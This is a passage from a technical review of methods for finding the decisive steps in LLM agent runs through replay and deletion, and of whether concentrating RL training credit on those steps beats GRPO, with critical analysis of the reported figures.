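where σ² is the variance of D and Δ is the true effect. In this example, chance in the two runs contributes 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.20, and the predictor's error contributes only 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Even a perfect predictor would barely reduce the noise. The method therefore suits training, where errors can cancel over thousands of decisions, and is a poor way to measure one decision.

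The researchers' accuracy test supports this. They built an artificial task with 2,000 decision points, where they could calculate every effect exactly. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116. The correction reduced this to 0.067, but only after they averaged 256 repetitions for each decision. If the remaining error is sampling noise, a corrected estimate from a single repetition would have a typical error about 16 times as large, or 1.07, which would make it much less accurate for any one decision than the uncorrected prediction.

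PCCC-RL replays a decision more often if its prediction is uncertain, if it has a large influence on training, or if replaying it takes little computation. Meng and colleagues used it to train a search agent with 7 billion parameters and a limit of 16 actions. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, the agent gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.7% and 36.8% of the time. Both figures were about 4 points higher than those of a method with the same access to replay but without the correction. The advantage after a single training update was too small to detect. For the same number of ordinary training runs, replay doubled the computation. The method also depends on accurate scoring, and with 20% of the scores wrong, the 36.8% success rate fell to 30.2%.

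### Predicting importance without replay

An engineer who already has many replays can train a program to predict the results of new ones. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) describe such a predictor for teams of agents in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*. The predictor uses 13 features of each event, such as its position in the network of messages, whether it stays in memory, and how uncertain the agent was. To train it, they removed one event at a time from recorded runs, replayed the rest without randomness and measured how much changed.

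The predictor selects five events per run. On kinds of runs it hadn't seen in training, its selections included 93% of the events that had a large effect in the replays, compared with 73% for a simple weighted sum of the same features and 45% for random selection. More uncertain events tended to have smaller effects, which is another reason to doubt entropy as a general sign of importance.

The 93% is less impressive than it looks, partly because about 42% of all events counted as having a large effect. Choosing five events at random from an 11-event run would find 45% of them on average, so many of the runs must have been short. In a 1,000-step run with five decisive steps, choosing five at random would find only 0.5% of them on average. The researchers also made most of the runs by converting question-answering and programming datasets into agent transcripts. The live runs came from a model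 with 1.7 billion parameters.

Cha and colleagues also trained a version of their predictor on the human labels in Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs. This version doesn't use a language model, but it identified the labeled step about as well as AgenTracer did, in 37% of the CaptainAgent runs and 24% of the Magentic-One runs. On the Magentic-One runs, always picking the longest step was right 19% of the time, the same as asking Claude Sonnet 4 directly. A predictor that needs little compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which steps to replay first, but its choices still need testing.

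### Deleting what the agent read

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document that a search agent had read and reran the rest of the task. They didn't have to choose an alternative action, because the change is always a deletion. Their agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 1,000 questions at temperature zero, with at most four searches per question. They tested 23,322 deletions, or about 23 per question.

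One study deleted documents from a search agent's runs and scored each deletion by whether the answer got worse, whether the next search found less relevant evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. It compared these scores with the standard test of a document's usefulness, in which a model sees only the question and that document. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of −0.026. In 35.7% of cases, deleting a document hurt the agent even though the document didn't help a model that read it alone.

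One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party. The agent needed her name to look up the party. A judge that rates each step by how close it seems to the answer could easily underrate that search.

The 35.7% figure probably overstates the share of documents that were essential. A deletion counts as harmful even if it only adds a turn and leaves the answer unchanged. Deleting a document also changes the prompt, which can alter what the agent does for reasons unrelated to the document's content. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that skewed scores on the standard test limit how far the figure can be trusted.

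Deletion measures the importance of information, not of the decision to search for it. If two different searches would have returned the passage about Lingle, the passage was essential but the choice between the searches wasn't.

### Small models and short tasks

These experiments used small models and fairly short runs:

| Study | Size of the agent's model | Limit on the length of a run |
|---|---|---|
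| Zhang | 7 billion parameters | 50 steps |
| Meng and colleagues | 7 billion | 16 actions |
| Aghzal and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 interactions with web pages |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 7 billion | 4 searches |

None of these studies included a task that takes a day, and it isn't obvious how longer tasks would change the results. A stronger agent repairs more of its mistakes, which should make individual decisions matter less. But a long project includes decisions that commit the agent to hours of work, such as the choice of a software design, which short household tasks lack. The results also depend on the agent's ability. When Zhang's agent repeated its original action in the failed runs, it succeeded only about 4% of the time, so most single changes had little chance of making the run succeed.

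An evaluator could replay a long run with much less computation by scoring each continuation before the run ends, for example when the agent next tests its code. If that point is 20 steps away on average, 160 continuations from each of 1,000 steps would take 3.2 million steps, equivalent to 3,200 full runs instead of 80,000. However, this would miss a bad design decision if the code kept passing its tests until the final hours.

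## Whether training on the important steps works better

Training is a practical test of the measures. If a measure correctly identifies the steps that decide the result, an agent should learn more when training concentrates on those steps.

The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each run's score with the group's average. Every step in a run gets that difference as its credit, so training encourages all the steps of an above-average run and discourages all the steps of a below-average one.

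If the research agent succeeds in six of eight runs, every step of a successful run, including the wording of the note, gets a credit of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and every step of a failed run gets −0.75. Giving every step in a run the same credit isn't wrong on average. Over many runs, each source's average credit is proportional to its advantage, while all wordings get the same average credit. But the credit is noisy, because in any one batch some wordings will do better than others by chance.

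### Methods that concentrate the credit

Shen and colleagues, who found that about a tenth of a search agent's decisions were highly critical, built a training method around that finding. It uses action entropy to choose where to look:

1. Run the agent on a question from the start, between one and eight times.
2. Find the state with the highest entropy relative to the number of actions already tried there. Draw another action and finish the run. Repeat this 16 times.
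3. Estimate the value of each state by averaging the values of the states its actions led to. An action's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.
4. Train only on actions from states where the agent tried more than one.

With a 4-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32 actions, this method trained on 32 actions per question, 72% fewer than the 115 for GRPO. The model's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 59.2, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. The saving applies only to the learning updates, because collecting the data took 141 actions per question, compared with 115 for GRPO. With a limit of ten actions, the two methods took about the same total computing time, 404 and 423 GPU-hours.

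Shen and colleagues also tried branching at random states, with the same kind of credit and nearly the same number of training actions. The F1 score fell from 58.4 to 56.2, slightly below GRPO's 57.0. This is good evidence that the choice of states matters and that entropy is a useful guide for this agent. But the paper's significance tests repeat only the evaluation of the trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The gain was also only 0.7 points for a weaker model with 3 billion parameters.

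Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, train an agent on critical steps from its failed runs. They credit the idea of focusing on critical steps to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which found that a small minority of high-entropy tokens drives much of the learning in mathematical reasoning. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions and rates them and the original from 0 to 1. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the researchers substitute the alternative and let the agent finish the task by itself. They keep the pair of actions only if the new run succeeds, and then train the agent to prefer the alternative to the original.

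The agent, a model with 8 billion parameters, had already learned from recorded examples. The new training raised its success rate from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and from 23% to 29% on 100 difficult search tasks. Li and colleagues report that the method needs supervision at only 16% of steps, which matches the share of pairs that passed the replay check, 671 of 4,126. Training on all 4,126 pairs gave only 43.6% on GAIA. Replay therefore seems to remove many bad examples, although the difference is about six questions.

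One successful replay is weak evidence that a particular step was critical. Suppose a step makes no difference, and the agent succeeds in 10% of continuations whatever it does there. If all five alternatives score well enough to try, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds and the step is counted as critical. Li and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with randomly chosen steps. When the successful alternatives came from the agent itself rather than the stronger model, at the same steps, the GAIA result was 42.7%, so half of the 13.6-point gain depended on having better actions to copy.

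*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* applies the idea to software agents. It uses the single-replay comparison described earlier to set the credit for at most four steps per run. It chooses steps where the agent was uncertain and favors edits over reading files. All other steps keep the credit they would get under GRPO.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. GRPO reached 36.7% in the same 40 hours on the same hardware, so the comparison accounts for the time spent on replay. The advantage depends on how long replay takes. In a shorter experiment, it was 2.8 points with the actual replay time, and it disappeared when the researchers made replay take four times as long.

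The gain could have come just from finding better runs to learn from. The researchers tested this with a version of the agent that had the same number of replays per run but used them only to replace a recorded run when a replay did better. With equal computing time, that version solved 34.4% of the problems, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from how the method assigns credit.

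The method also selected steps better than chance. Of the steps it selected, 28% were in the top 10% by measured effect, compared with 10% for random selection. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish any step's causal role. Each effect was estimated from only four replays, so some of the largest were probably due to chance.

### Even credit beats visible progress

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, reached the opposite conclusion about concentrating credit. Their main experiment used the retail tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent handles requests such as exchanging a product, and a program checks the store's database at the end. The researchers collected one batch of runs from a 14-billion-parameter model and trained several copies of the model on it, changing only the reward or how they distributed it. They repeated this with five random seeds.

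One copy of the agent learned only from success or failure. The others got partial credit for each database field that ended up correct, distributed across turns in one of three ways. The even version gave each run's credit to every turn. The progress version divided it among the turns that brought the database closer to the correct state. The shuffled control moved the same amounts to random turns. The scores below are the average share of required changes that the agent got right on new tasks.

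| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Success or failure, even credit | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, even | 0.563 |
| Partial credit, progress turns | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

Crediting the turns that made progress worked no better than crediting random turns, and both were worse than even credit. Across four seeds, random turns came out ahead of progress turns by 0.014, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which is too wide to rule out a real benefit from crediting progress. Zhou and colleagues got a more precise result on BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools. Compared with even credit, crediting progress lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points and crediting random turns lowered it by 3.4. The interval for the difference between those two was within 3.1 points either way.

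They attribute this to the checker measuring too little of the work. To exchange a product, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement before it can record the exchange. A successful run needs five to eight such steps, but the lookups don't change the database. In 98% of runs, all the measured progress came from a single turn, the final change. Credit for progress therefore rewards only that turn, not the lookups that made it possible. Crediting one random turn also leaves most of the steps without credit.

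If this explanation is right, spreading the same total credit over more of the chain should help. Zhou and colleagues tested this on BFCL with another model and 20 seeds. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns. The drop was 1.7 points when the credit was spread over the roughly three steps visible to the checker, and it disappeared when the credit was spread over every tool call. This is the strongest support for their explanation, since the total credit was the same each time.

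They also built an artificial task in which they could control how much of the chain the checker saw. Spreading credit evenly worked better than targeting it until the checker saw about 81% of the chain, after which targeting worked better. For chains of four to ten steps, the crossover was between 75% and 91%. The checker sees about 15% of the chain in τ²-bench and 40% in BFCL.

But the crossover hasn't appeared with a real language model. When Zhou and colleagues gave the training program correct labels for which lookups were useful, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. The 80% figure is therefore specific to the artificial task and isn't a general threshold. All the real-model comparisons stop after one training update, because after that each copy would collect different runs. An agent trained for longer could learn different steps from different batches.

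### Whether the results conflict

Visible progress is a poor measure of a step's importance. A checker applied only to the research agent's final answer would assign all the credit to submitting the answer and none to choosing the source, even though that choice has the largest effect on success. Zhou and colleagues show that credit based on visible progress does no better than random credit. They didn't test credit based on replay, which can detect the effect of a lookup even if the lookup changes nothing in the database.

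The methods also differ in how they treat the remaining steps:

| Method | How it chooses steps | How it sets their credit | Credit for other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Entropy | Branching runs | None |
| Li and colleagues | Ratings by a stronger model | A successful replay | None |
| *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* | Entropy and type of action | Recorded score minus one replay | Same as GRPO |
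| Zhou and colleagues, progress version | Visible progress | Share of that progress | None |

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* avoids the coverage problem because most steps keep their usual credit. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. A judge compares successful and failed runs and proposes a stretch of steps that may explain the difference. The agent then finishes the task several times from just before that stretch and several times from just after it. If its success rate is higher from just after, those steps get a bonus on top of their GRPO credit. Averaged over three sets of tasks, the relative gains over GRPO were 9.9% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The method also beat a version of GRPO that used the same number of runs.

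Shen and colleagues' method gives no credit to most steps and still beats GRPO, which is harder to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' warning that any concentration of credit risks leaving out too much of the chain. One likely reason is that an agent may have nothing left to learn about a necessary step. If an agent always looks up the customer first, more credit for the lookup will hardly change its behavior. The agent in τ²-bench completed the whole chain in only about 70% of runs, so it still had something to learn about the lookups. Concentrating credit should do less harm once an agent has mastered the routine steps.

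### Other reasons for a training gain

A large training gain doesn't show that a method measured importance correctly. The gain may come from having better actions to copy, which accounted for half of it in Li and colleagues' work, or from the size of the update. Zhou and colleagues found that giving every turn the full credit, instead of dividing it among the turns, raised the success rate by 3.3 points without changing which turns got credit. That is as large as some gains other researchers attribute to finding the right steps.

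Training on fewer steps can also keep an agent's behavior more varied. Under Shen and colleagues' method, the agent's entropy stayed higher than under GRPO, and they think this explains why it did better on some unfamiliar tasks. Random selection might also preserve some of that variety. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing any claim that targeting helps against a shuffled control, which gives the same amount of credit to the same number of randomly chosen steps. Shen and colleagues' random branching is close to such a control.

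Individual estimates can also be badly wrong even when training works, as with Tan and colleagues' hindsight scores. Errors from single replays cancel over many runs, but errors in Jung and colleagues' method don't, because only positive differences earn a bonus. With eight continuations from each end of a stretch of steps and a success rate of 80%, a stretch that made no difference would still get an average bonus of about 0.08.

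Like resampling, the test can also miss decisions that matter if the agent already makes them correctly every time.
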